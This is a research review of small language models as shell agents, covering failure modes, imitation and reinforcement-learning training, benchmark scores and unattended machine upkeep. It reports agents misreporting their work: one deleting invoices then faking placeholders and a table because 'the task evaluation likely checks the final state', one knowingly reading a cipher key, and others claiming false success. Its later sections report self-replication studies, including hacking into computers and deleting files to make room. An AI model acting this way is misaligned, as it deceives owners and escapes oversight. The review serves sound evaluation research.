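When an agent writes a file with a heredoc that ends in `END`, the shell treats everything after the first line as text for the file until it reaches a line containing only `END`. If the agent puts a space before that word, the shell keeps waiting, and every later command becomes more text. In one failure that *Terminal-World* analyses, a model with 32 billion parameters made this mistake. The model correctly noted that the terminal was stuck and decided to press Ctrl-C, but when its first attempt to escape failed, it went into a loop instead of looking for another way out.

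How often this happens is unknown, but it depends heavily on the harness. Gandhi and colleagues told their agent to use options that suppress questions, such as `-y` for many installers, and Xie and colleagues told theirs to put a time limit on any long-running command. These instructions are easy to add and worth copying for a small model that handles interactive programs badly.

Changes to the shell can also disappear without an error message. In some harnesses each command starts in a new shell, so moving to a folder or setting a password in one command has no effect on the next. Others keep one shell open for the whole attempt. An agent that assumes the wrong arrangement may write files in the wrong place or start a program without its settings. On SetupBench, Arora and colleagues saw large models lose their changes when a session ended, but there seem to be no counts for small models.

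An agent can also lose a requirement when the harness summarises a long transcript. This was the largest group of failures in the error analysis of *Meta-Task* (2026), at 47.3%. In one *Terminal-World* attempt, the model reached its context limit at step 21 and again at step 23. The problem is likely to be worse on a home computer, where the graphics card leaves less room for the transcript. Keeping the original instruction outside the summary and sending it in full every time would reduce the risk.

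### Deleted documents and a made-up result

Few of the commands that agents run can do lasting damage. Bin and colleagues flagged 0.5% of commands on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SetupBench for matching patterns of irreversible changes, excessive permissions, the handling of secrets and similar risks. Many of the flagged commands may have been harmless in context, but a single command can be enough to do lasting damage, as a run of Ivison and colleagues' TMAX-9B showed.

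In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, an agent had to sort a set of financial documents and extract the amounts from the invoices into a file called `summary.csv`. While working, it accidentally deleted the original documents. It searched for them, found nothing, and concluded in its reasoning that they were "truly gone."

The agent recognised that it could no longer do the task properly, but instead of stopping and reporting the loss, it made what it called "a pragmatic decision". It planned to write a script that would have processed the documents if they had still existed, create placeholder files for the script to run on, and produce the summary from what it believed the correct categories and amounts to be. Its stated reason was that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state". It then created the placeholders under the names of the lost documents and wrote the table by hand. The verifier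 failed the attempt with a score of 0.

Ivison and colleagues found one other clear case in the same runs. The task was to recover a cipher's key by analysing its output, but the agent's program read the key from the cipher's internal data. The model wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating and that it had to fix it, then submitted the program anyway because the instructions didn't forbid it. That attempt also scored 0. Both cases came from a light check of the runs, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

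Larger models also fake results. In 26% of the failures that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent claimed success and invented evidence for it. In 84% of those cases, the agent began inventing evidence at or after the lock-in, when it was no longer going to succeed honestly. TMAX-9B likewise began to fake its result only after it had deleted the material for a real one.

The verifier caught the fake because the person who wrote the verifier had worked out in advance what a correct result looked like. Someone who asks an agent to tabulate a year's invoices usually hasn't done that. They would find a script, a folder of files with familiar names and a table of believable amounts. They wouldn't see the problem by opening the table, but they probably would if they opened one of the documents.

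An automatic test may not reveal it either. For example, a test that checked only for `summary.csv` and the right column headings would have accepted the hand-made table. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the 14,601 training tasks they had first generated, and it rated the verifiers in 76.4% of them too weak to ensure that the agent had finished the work. The team then had most of these rewritten. The percentage is approximate because it relies on one model's assessment of tests that another model wrote.

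The score also understates the damage. In a benchmark, an agent that deletes every document gets the same 0 as one that does nothing, and the next attempt starts with fresh copies. On someone's own computer, the documents would be gone, and the placeholders would make the loss harder to notice. A backup program might save the placeholders over the last good copies. The owner can prevent most of this by giving the agent a copy of the documents and keeping the originals where the agent can't write to them.

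## Why have small models improved at shell work?

Small models have improved at shell work because developers have released stronger base models and researchers have trained some of them further on terminal tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-8B solved 0.9% of tasks and the newer Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.0%. Ivison and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning to make TMAX-9B, which solved 33.0%. The newer base model therefore added 20 percentage points and the terminal training added 12.

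The two causes can overlap, because developers may also train their base models on terminal work. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) built on the Qwen2.5-Coder models because the newer Qwen3-Coder had already been optimised for terminal work. If Qwen3.5 had similar training, some of its 20 points also came from that training.

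For models of this size, a newer base seems to have mattered more than the terminal training that outside researchers could add. Ivison and colleagues trained the older Qwen3-8B on terminal tasks with imitation and reinforcement learning, which raised its score on version 2.1 from 1.1% to 6.4%. *Terminal-World* was more successful, bringing the same model to 15.7% on version 2.0 in the Terminus 2 harness. Xie and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B in that harness without any extra training, and it scored 22.5%.

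### Imitating a larger model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a small model to predict what a stronger model, called the teacher, wrote next in its recorded trajectories. For the Nemotron-Terminal models, Pi and colleagues collected 490,520 trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2, which solves about 38% of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Nearly half of the trajectories came from existing collections of maths, programming and bug-fixing problems. A script put each problem into the Terminus 2 prompt without adding tests. For the rest, a language model wrote new terminal tasks. It adapted some from scientific and algorithmic problems, adding input files, a place to save the answer and tests. It created others from a list of basic skills, usually combining three to five per task. One such task might involve parsing a log, finding a faulty process and writing a report.

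The team prepared nine containers, one for each subject area, because building one for each task would have been slow. DeepSeek-V3.2 then worked through the tasks in Terminus 2. The team removed any prompt that shared a run of 14 tokens with a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, but kept the attempts that failed or didn't finish.

The larger models gained most from these trajectories. On version 2.0, Qwen3-8B improved by about 10 points, Qwen3-14B by 16 and Qwen3-32B by 24. The largest model scored barely higher than the smallest before training and twice as high afterwards. The larger models probably already had more knowledge of Linux and programming, but couldn't yet apply it over many turns in a terminal.

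The purpose-built tasks helped more than the adapted ones. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4% when trained only on tasks invented from the skills list, almost as much as the 13.0% it scored with all the training data. It scored 5.4% when trained only on the adapted maths problems, even though there were more of them.

### Fewer trajectories, from better tasks

Later projects got similar or better results with far fewer trajectories. The table gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in percent.

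| Training data | Trajectories | Teacher | 7–8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3) | | | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 490,520 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 27.4 |
| TerminalTraj | 50,733 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 10.1 | 19.1 | 22.0 |
| Terminal-World | 5,723 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.7 | 21.3 | 31.5 |
| CLI-Universe | 6,000 | Kimi K2.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 33.4 |

The models trained on TerminalTraj, a dataset from Wu and colleagues, started from Qwen2.5-Coder, which scores between 0% and 4.5%. The other trained models started from Qwen3.

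Wu and colleagues built 32,325 working containers and about a million tasks from almost 900,000 code repositories. The teacher's work passed the tests in only about 5% of cases, and they trained only on those trajectories. *Terminal-World* starts from 1,000 popular "agent skills", guides that people write to tell an agent how to do a particular job. The teacher follows instructions drawn from the guide, but the small model is never given them. The whole set cost about $1,000 in model fees.

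In *CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an agent researches each task in real documentation and bug reports before building it. Another agent then attempts the task without help. *CLI-Universe* keeps the task only if this attempt fails and an attempt with a hint succeeds, which removes easy and impossible tasks. About a third of the original candidates pass all the checks.

Hua and colleagues also compared three of these datasets at equal size by training Qwen3-32B on 6,000 trajectories from each. The model scored 18.0% with TerminalTraj, 28.9% with Nemotron-Terminal and 33.4% with CLI-Universe. The teacher models differed, so the tasks may not explain the whole gap. The Nemotron-Terminal result is more surprising, because 6,000 trajectories did at least as well as Pi and colleagues' full set of 490,520. Much of the full set may have added little at 32 billion parameters, though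 Pi and colleagues found that their 8- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving with more data. Different test conditions may also explain part of the result.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the teacher's failed attempts in the training data. On the purpose-built Nemotron-Terminal tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.4% with all the attempts and 5.1% with only the successful ones, but the successful set was less than a third of the size. *Terminal-World* made a fairer comparison, using sets of the same size. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.1% with 2,300 successful trajectories and 12.4% with a reduced set that didn't exclude failures, a difference of only two tasks. Hua and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3-32B, which scored 33.4% with 6,000 successes and 28.2% with all 10,000 attempts. Removing failures usually removes the hardest tasks as well.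 This may have mattered less for CLI-Universe, whose tasks were all hard enough that an agent failed them without a hint.

Training by imitation doesn't seem to stop small models from repeating themselves. Hua and colleagues compared their 32-billion-parameter model directly with four large models by having GPT-5.4 name the main cause of each failure on version 2.0. Repeated steps were the main cause of 23% of the small model's failures and at most 7% of any large model's.

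### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning the model attempts the tasks itself, so it needs no teacher to imitate, but it does need a large supply of tasks with reliable tests. The TMAX recipe produces the tasks and trains on them in six steps:

1. **Sample a task.** A program picks values on nine axes: subject area, type of skill, specific skills, imagined user, programming language, length, kinds of command, supplied material and kind of verifier. One draw might call for a system administration task of moderate length, with several services that work together and a verifier that sends them requests.
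2. **Build it.** Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes the instruction, the container recipe, any files the task needs and the verifier.
3. **Repair it.** GPT-5.6 Sol checks each task for faults. Besides the many weak verifiers, it found that 10.9% of the tasks left the answer or the tests where the agent could find them. Only 7.7% had no fault. It repaired 12,440 of the 14,601 tasks, and the team dropped those it couldn't fix, leaving 13,565.
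4. **Attempt it.** The model tries each task 32 times, with up to 64 commands per attempt. Each round of training uses eight tasks, or 256 attempts.
5. **Reward it.** An attempt earns 1 if the verifier passes and 0 if it fails.
6. **Compare the attempts.** Training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the successful attempts and less likely to act as it did in the failed ones. If all 32 attempts earned the same reward, the program discards them and tries another task.

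The sixth step depends on how each attempt compares with the others at the same task:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

Suppose 8 of the 32 attempts pass. The average reward is 8 ÷ 32 = 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all 32 pass, the average is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. If all 32 fail, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. In both cases the parameters don't change, because the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Some failures may have come much closer to passing than others, but a pass-or-fail reward gives them all 0.

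On hard tasks, a larger group of attempts is more likely to include both successes and failures. If the model has a 5% chance of success, eight attempts will all fail about 66% of the time (0.95^8), compared with 19% for 32 attempts (0.95^32). Even with 32 attempts, the 9-billion-parameter model failed every time on roughly 40% of the tasks. Mixed results also become less likely when tasks are too easy. When Ivison and colleagues trained on Endless Terminals, an older and easier set, the model eventually solved so many tasks on every attempt that each round needed up to seven times the minimum number of attempts.

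The training was also unstable, and performance often collapsed after about 300 rounds. Larger groups and higher numerical precision in the model's last layer helped. More reliable containers made a surprisingly large difference, sometimes allowing a run to continue smoothly to 1,000 rounds. This is probably because a broken container can make a good attempt fail, so training discourages the right behaviour.

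A standard run lasted 500 rounds, or at least 128,000 attempts, and took one to two days on eight servers with data-centre graphics cards. Renting the containers from a commercial service would have cost about $3,150 for the 9-billion-parameter model. The finished model runs on a home graphics card, but training it this way requires far more computing power.

### Why the gain disappeared at 27 billion parameters

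Ivison and colleagues applied the same recipe to four sizes of model. The table gives scores before and after training, in percent.

| Base model | 2.1, before | 2.1, after | Lite, before | Lite, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.9 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.5 | 24.6 | 33.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.5 | 29.6 | 49.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.6 | 43.9 | 74.2 | 77.4 |

The trained models' scores on the Lite set are probably slightly too high. The team saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that scored best on that set, which favours versions that did well by chance. The version 2.1 scores are less prone to this bias. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models each gained 9.1 points on that test, more than three standard errors, and the trained 4-billion model scored above the untrained 9-billion one. The 27-billion model gained 0.3 points,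 far less than the standard error of about 2.5.

Ivison and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.6-27B was harder to improve because it was already so good. It is the only model in the table from the newer Qwen3.6 generation, so the results can't separate the effect of size from that of generation. But size alone is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen3-32B, which started at 3.4%, gained more from imitation than the smaller Qwen3 models did. A model that starts at 44% has probably already learned much of what these tasks teach. It will also solve more of them in all 32 attempts, which leaves fewer to learn from.

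Still, a model that starts at that level can improve. *T1* describes the training of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which started at 43.8% on version 2.1, almost the same as Qwen3.6-27B. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 64.0%. The first reinforcement learning run used pass-or-fail rewards and never beat the fine-tuned model. The successful run gave credit for each test passed. If a task has ten tests, an attempt that passes seven earns more than an attempt that passes two, even though both fail the task.

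The 122-billion-parameter model is too large to count as small, and *T1* also used different tasks and allowed more than 300 turns per attempt, so the reward may be only part of the explanation. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026), which also used graded rewards, a model built on Qwen3.5-27B passed more of the verifiers' checks as reinforcement learning continued. A model of this size can therefore still learn from terminal tasks, although progress on training tasks doesn't guarantee a better benchmark score. The flat result for TMAX-27B looks more like a limit of that recipe than of 27-billion-parameter models. Running the same recipe with partial credit would help test this.

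### Why older examples made a newer model worse

Ivison and colleagues tried starting Qwen3.5-9B's training with imitation before they settled on reinforcement learning alone. They assembled 327,299 trajectories, nearly three quarters of them from Nemotron-Terminal. Training on this set lowered the model's Lite score from 41.9% to 31.3% in an early version of their harness. The same data raised Qwen3-8B's score from 7.3% to 16.4%.

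The harm is clear only on the Lite set. On version 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B scored 16.1% before this training and 16.9% after it, which is no real change. Still, the newer model got no measurable benefit from hundreds of thousands of examples that had helped an older one.

Ivison and colleagues blame weak teacher models. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3.2, a teacher, solves far more of Terminal-Bench 2.0 than Qwen3.5-9B does. They also tried training on a smaller set of trajectories from Qwen3.6-27B, which solves twice as many tasks as Qwen3.5-9B. The Lite score fell to 35.5%, though the drop could be due to chance.

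A model that imitates a teacher also copies its habits, which may be worse than its own. *FACET* (2026) reports that Nemotron-Terminal trajectories average about six turns. During reinforcement learning on the TMAX tasks, Qwen3.5-9B typically took 25 to 30 steps. The counts aren't fully comparable, because one turn in Terminus 2 can contain several commands. But a model that learns to finish in six turns may stop before it has found a mistake or checked its work.

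Newer examples that were closer to the model's own mistakes did help. Xie and colleagues let Qwen3.5-9B fail at a task, saved the state of the machine, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro take over. Fine-tuning Qwen on about 6,000 successful rescues raised its score on version 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%. They then used reinforcement learning in which the model sometimes started from one of its own recent failures and tried 16 times to recover. This raised the score to 34.8%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The size of each gain is uncertain because the paper gives no margins of error, and the gain from fine-tuning is only five tasks.

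The finished model, ReTerm-9B, probably isn't much better than TMAX-9B. Xie and colleagues list TMAX-9B at 27.2%, which seems to be the score of an earlier version. ReTerm-9B leads the later version, which scored 33.0%, by less than two tasks.

### Tasks that the small model wrote itself

Most of these projects rely on a stronger model to write the tasks or demonstrate the solutions. Ivison and colleagues also tried training without a stronger model, by having Qwen3.5-9B write, check and repair about 3,100 tasks and then training that same model on them.

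| Tasks used to train Qwen3.5-9B | Lite | 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| Written by Qwen3.5-9B, repaired | 62.0% | 27.3% |
| Written by Gemini 3 Pro, before repair | 59.8% | 27.3% |
| Written by Gemini 3 Pro, repaired | 65.6% | 29.6% |

The model got about three quarters of the full gain from less than a quarter as many tasks. This is possible because a model can write a task without being able to solve it. Ivison and colleagues compare this to sudoku, where making a puzzle is easier than solving one. For example, a model can put a wrong path into one of forty configuration files and write a test that requests a web page. Finding the wrong path takes more skill. The reward comes from running the test, so the solution can be better than any the model could have produced when it wrote the task.

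The result suggests that small models can improve at this stage without a stronger model's help, though people still designed the nine axes, the prompts and the training program. The experiment covered only one round, so it doesn't show whether an improved model could write harder tasks and improve again, or whether the gains would run out quickly.

### Did the training only fit the benchmark?

These gains would be less useful if the models had only learned the style of Terminal-Bench tasks or the quirks of one harness. The harness does matter. The table shows how many percentage points each team's 9-billion-parameter model improved in four harnesses.

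| Harness | TMAX-9B, Lite | ReTerm-9B, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own, used in training | 16.2 | 14.6 |
| OpenHands | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| Terminus 2 | 8.2 | 10.1 |

Both models improved most in the harness they were trained in, so part of the improvement comes from familiarity with that harness. But about half or more of the improvement remained in every other harness, including those with a very different format.

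The training also improved results on other kinds of work, which memorising Terminal-Bench tasks would not explain. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects, TMAX-9B's score rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its score rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because the model had learned to use the terminal on geometry problems. Xie and colleagues found similar gains in bug fixing and mathematics, and an 11-point gain in editing spreadsheets.

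Much of the gain seems to come from practice at working over many turns with a reliable reward, whatever the tasks are about. Perhaps the strongest evidence comes from training on data that had little to do with the benchmark. When Ivison and colleagues applied their recipe to SWE-Smith, a collection of bug-fixing tasks, Qwen3.5-9B reached 27.3% on version 2.1. This was 2.3 points below the result with the TMAX tasks, a difference within the margin of error. The much easier Endless Terminals tasks gave 28.4%. The elaborate design of the TMAX tasks may therefore matter less than their creators hoped.

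The choice of training data can still matter. Reinforcement learning on the TerminalTraj tasks lowered the version 2.1 score to 15.9%. PIPer, the model trained only to write installation scripts, improved at that job and got worse at general terminal tasks.

There is less evidence on operational work. CLI-Universe's 32-billion-parameter model gained 41.7 points in Terminal-Bench 2.0's system administration category, a large gain, but the category has only nine tasks, and the gain amounts to 15 more successes in 36 attempts. The TMAX tasks also cover many of the same subject areas as Terminal-Bench, and none of the other tests above involve keeping a service running. Terminal-Bench 3.0 and later versions would be a better check because their tasks are newer than most of this training data, but there seem to be no scores for TMAX-9B or ReTerm-9B on them.

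## What do the results say about an agent left to run its own machine?

No published test seems to have put a small model in charge of the computer it runs on and left it there for weeks. Benchmarks test something easier, because people prepare the machine, describe the problem and check the result.

| | In a benchmark | On an unattended machine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | a fresh container | whatever earlier jobs left behind |
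| The problem | the instruction describes it | the agent has to notice it |
| The end | the attempt stops after one task | the next job starts on the same machine |
| The check | a verifier inspects the result | the agent's own judgement, unless the owner has set up something better |

Benchmarks also protect the model from the agent's mistakes. The model normally runs outside the container, so the agent can keep working even after it breaks the container. An agent that runs its own machine doesn't have this protection. If it installs a graphics driver that stops the model from loading, it can't undo the change.

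We can use the scores to estimate roughly how often an agent would complete several jobs in a row, and a few studies come closer to testing continuous operation. Together, these suggest a small model could do a good deal of routine upkeep if something other than the model checks its work. Without that check, it probably couldn't run its own machine for months.

### Five jobs in a row

Suppose that an agent has a 73% chance of completing each job, which is Alibaba's score for Qwen3.8-27B on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With one attempt at each of five jobs, the chance that all five succeed is

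0.73^5 ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

Now suppose that the agent gets up to three attempts at each job, and a reliable check tells it whether to try again. It fails a job only if all three attempts fail, so the chance of completing all five is

(1 − 0.27^3)^5 ≈ 0.91, or 91%.

With the 58.4% that Vals AI measured for the same model, the two results are 7% and 69%.

Even at 98% per job, the success rate with three attempts, the agent is more likely than not to have left at least one job undone after 35 jobs. To have an even chance of completing every job for a year, at one job a day, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% per job.

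This calculation depends on four unreliable assumptions: all jobs are equally difficult, failures are independent, the agent notices every failure, and a failed attempt does no damage.

### Unequal jobs and related failures

The table compares three invented agents that all average 73%, with the five jobs chosen at random.

| Chance of success on each job | All five, one attempt each | All five, up to three attempts each |
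|---|---|---|
| 73% on every job | 21% | 91% |
| 96% on half the jobs, 50% on the rest | 21% | 72% |
| 100% on 73% of jobs, 0% on the rest | 21% | 21% |

Real agents seem to be somewhere between the extremes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of repeated runs published by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. If the runs had been independent, that would have happened in about 60% of the sets. The 91% is therefore probably too optimistic, even with a perfect check.

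The owner can also benefit when failures are related. If the five jobs are the same backup check repeated every Monday, an agent that can do it will probably succeed all five times. But one full disk can make the backup, the database and the software update fail on the same night.

Multiplying success rates also means assuming that the risk of failure stays constant as the work goes on. Ord proposed this model for single tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It predicts that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as tasks it completes half the time. METR measured a ratio of a quarter to a sixth in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

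Zhao shows that the same data could arise if the risk stayed constant within each task but some tasks were riskier than others. The difference matters to an owner because an agent that has worked for an hour without trouble has become safer only if the risk falls over time. Tasks that are harder to begin with will stay hard however often the agent meets them. Repeated runs give some evidence against a falling risk, but only under assumptions that METR's data can't confirm.

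### Failures that go unnoticed or do damage

A retry is useful only if the agent knows that it failed and the job is still possible. Let p be the chance of success on one attempt, q = 1 − p the chance of failure, and c the share of failures that meet both conditions. With up to three attempts, the chance of completing a job is

p(1 + qc + (qc)^2).

If c is 1, this gives 98%, as before. On DeployBench, agents reported success in 60 of 181 failed attempts, so c was at most about two thirds. With c at two thirds and p still at 73%, the chance of completing one job falls to 89%, and the chance of completing all five falls to 54%. For small models, c could easily be lower.

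An unnoticed failure also becomes the starting point for the next job. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well models recover from earlier mistakes. They collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in customer-service and app tasks, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored the situation just after each mistake and had 12 models continue from there. To recover completely, a model had to correct the mistake, do no other damage and finish the task. In tasks with a live customer, it also had to tell the customer about the mistake.

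OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, the best model, recovered from a mistake without help in 16% of cases. Gemma 4 31B recovered in 3% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in 1%. Telling the models that there was a mistake, or even where it was, hardly helped most of them. A specific repair plan raised the three scores to 27%, 12% and 9%. Some of the mistakes were impossible to fix, so even a perfect agent would have scored below 100%. But in the customer-service and scripted-request cases where Dokme and colleagues had already found a working fix, the best model still recovered only 54% of the time when given the plan.

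An agent could finish the next task and still leave an earlier mistake in place. This happened in 40 of the 84 successful attempts in one group of app tasks, and in some of them the mistake was a duplicate payment. On a server, an agent could complete tonight's update without correcting last week's wrong setting. Recovery may be easier in a shell, which these tasks didn't involve, because many mistakes there produce an error message. But a command that succeeds on the wrong file looks normal, as does turning on roaming for the wrong phone line.

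Mistakes may also become more common as a run gets longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models, including two with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on artificial tasks made of many dependent steps. In long runs, the models got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third, and they rarely recovered from an error. Shortening the history made the decline steeper, which is a problem for models on home graphics cards, where long transcripts often don't fit. The paper's forecasts for real work are less reliable because they don't follow from its formula. A success rate of 61% per step would give about 2% over eight steps, but the paper projects 42%.

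### Routine upkeep and rare faults

Routine upkeep may well be easier than benchmark tasks, since Terminal-Bench's developers retire tasks that have become too easy. On most days, a home server needs nothing harder than a disk space check or an update. Ordinary programs such as systemd and scheduled scripts can already do much of this. Many failed jobs can also wait until the next day to be fixed.

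A modest model can be dependable if its owner limits it to jobs it does well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliability is separate from ability, and that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. The researchers tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their measures include whether an agent gives the same result each time and whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. An owner choosing a model to maintain a machine should probably care more about these measures than about a few extra points on Terminal-Bench.

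The case against leaving an agent to run its own machine is that the machine's survival depends on whether the agent can repair serious faults, however well it does the easy jobs. Suppose an agent does all its routine work perfectly, but six times a year a fault occurs that will stop the model for good unless the agent repairs it. If it repairs 73% of these faults, its chance of getting through the year is 0.73^6, or about 15%. With one such fault a year, the chance is 73%. A 73% repair rate may be too optimistic, since Qwen3-14B repaired only about 23% of faults in live Kubernetes tests, though newer small models can probably do better. Nobody seems to have measured how often such faults occur on a machine that runs an agent.

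Which argument is stronger depends mostly on whether anyone checks the machine. If the owner checks it every weekend, a fatal fault means losing a few days, and the agent may be worth having for the routine work alone. If nobody ever checks, the rare faults matter far more, and the evidence on small models is weakest for those faults.

### Starting a working copy of itself

Some of the most relevant tests come from research on whether an AI system could copy itself to another computer. The system has to install its own model and harness there and get them running, as an agent would have to do to rebuild its own machine.

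RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute released in 2025, splits self-replication into separate skills in four areas: obtaining resources, copying the model's parameters, installing the model on a computer, and keeping it there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. They note that RepliBench never tests the skills in one continuous process. Pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, is also a lenient measure for a process in which every stage has to succeed.

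In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) told each of 32 models to create a running copy of itself in a second container and gave it the credentials it needed. The model had to transfer its files, find and install missing packages, and start both the copied model and its harness. Each model had ten trials, and a trial succeeded if both programs were running and the copy answered a greeting.

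Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once, and Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of trials. The paper describes Qwen2.5-14B as small enough for a mid-range PC. The results section gives its success rate as 30%, but the introduction gives 10% for a 14-billion-parameter model. With only ten trials, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The study is good evidence that small models from 2024 could sometimes install and start their own software, but much weaker evidence that they could maintain it. The models ran on data-centre graphics cards, and the researchers supplied the access and reset the containers before every trial. An earlier two-model study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), required the copy to keep running after the process ended. A reply to one greeting shows that the copy is running at that moment,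 but not that it will still be working the next day.

Pan and colleagues also set up the second container with missing software, occupied ports or too little disk space. Qwen2.5-72B, which is not a small model, still succeeded, but it stopped other services and deleted existing files to make room for itself. A test that checks only whether the copy responds would pass this run, even though the machine's owner might consider it a disaster.

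Air and colleagues at Palisade Research made the task harder in May 2026 by also requiring agents to break into the second computer, which they had deliberately made vulnerable and left undefended. Excluding trials in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of 48 trials (33%), and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 4 of 31 (13%). The older Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of trials, though it had to copy another model because its own parameters aren't public.

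The later stages are the ones relevant to upkeep. Qwen3.6-27B gained full control of the second computer in about 28 trials and produced a working copy in 16. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained control in about 25 and produced a working copy in only four. Moving and starting the software was the main obstacle, particularly for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to three computers in under three hours, with each copy setting up the next. The researchers ended the run while the last copy was still working, so how long it would have lasted is unknown.

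Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes outside experts who objected that the systems were full of deliberate weaknesses, that the researchers had told the models to replicate, and that copying a very large model would probably attract attention on a monitored network. The last objection applies less to small models, because their files are much smaller. The first two concern the threat to other people's computers and cast little doubt on the models' ability to install their own software.

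### Keeping a service running

Starting a service and keeping it healthy call for different skills. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents a service on a Kubernetes cluster and asked them to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as demand changed. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B restored the service in all ten of its trials but started more copies than it needed in eight of them. Qwen3-8B, also with reasoning on, restored the service in seven of ten trials and started too many copies in five. Claude Sonnet 4 restored the service in all ten and never started too many copies.

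Zhang and colleagues present this as a test of self-replication risk and argue that success rates measure it poorly, since a careful model and a reckless one can both score 100%. The agents used the cluster's ordinary function for adding copies, so the experiment is better evidence about wasteful administration than about models spreading to new machines. Such waste could still cause a crash on a home computer, where a second copy of the model may not fit in the graphics card's memory and starting it could bring down the first.

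The closest thing to a long-running test is *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which ran six agents around the clock for two weeks. Each agent had its own virtual machine with permanent storage and shell access. Twenty researchers gave the agents work and also tried to trick them. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus, so none used a small model.

The agents often got stuck while setting up their own machines, and people had to install missing software by hand. One agent set up an email service by itself over several hours, but this kind of success was unusual. The harness could wake an agent every 30 minutes or at scheduled times, so that it could look for problems unprompted. But scheduled jobs often failed to start, and the agents rarely used the feature even after an update had fixed some of the faults. People started most of the work. In several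 cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed that it had not.

Immature software caused much of this, and agents that nobody is trying to trick should do better. Still, Shapira and colleagues used large models and had people available to restart things. The models also ran outside the virtual machines, so an agent couldn't disable its own model by breaking its machine. A small model running on a home computer would have none of these advantages.

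An agent that runs for months also depends on its notes, because its early work no longer fits in its context. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 to 200 working sessions with six models and ten ways of storing memories. Accuracy generally fell over time even though the models stayed the same. Summaries lost exact values, similar entries got mixed up, and agents gave outdated values. Switching models could also make the memory lose facts it had kept, which matters to anyone who installs each new small model as it comes out.

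The test didn't involve a shell. An agent that administers a machine can check its notes against the machine itself, while a personal assistant may have nothing to check against. If the notes give the wrong port for the database, the agent can read the right one from the configuration file. But the machine often holds no record of why someone changed a setting, and an agent that has lost the reason may change it back.

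### Local models in everyday use

In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026), Alex Ellis, who runs a small company that makes infrastructure software, gives an anecdotal account of using local models for real work. He discusses the 27B and 35B-A3B Qwen models and runs his on a professional graphics card, which he says paid for itself within two or three months. He still can't trust the model unsupervised. He says its worst faults are endless loops and made-up information, and that these show up most when users compress a model to fit a consumer card.

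Migdał found no large loss from 4-bit compression in tests on Terminal-Bench. Migdał and Ellis could both be right, since a benchmark ends a looping attempt and counts one failure, while a loop on an unattended machine can continue all night. Ellis may also have meant heavier compression.

*Building a Reliable Local Coding Agent* reports similar trouble with Qwen 3.6 in programming work. The model often gave plausible summaries of its work without evidence that it had done it. The proposed solution is a runner, an ordinary program that decides which files the model may change, runs the required tests itself and alone declares a job finished. In the earlier calculation, the runner raises c because it detects failures that the model would have missed.

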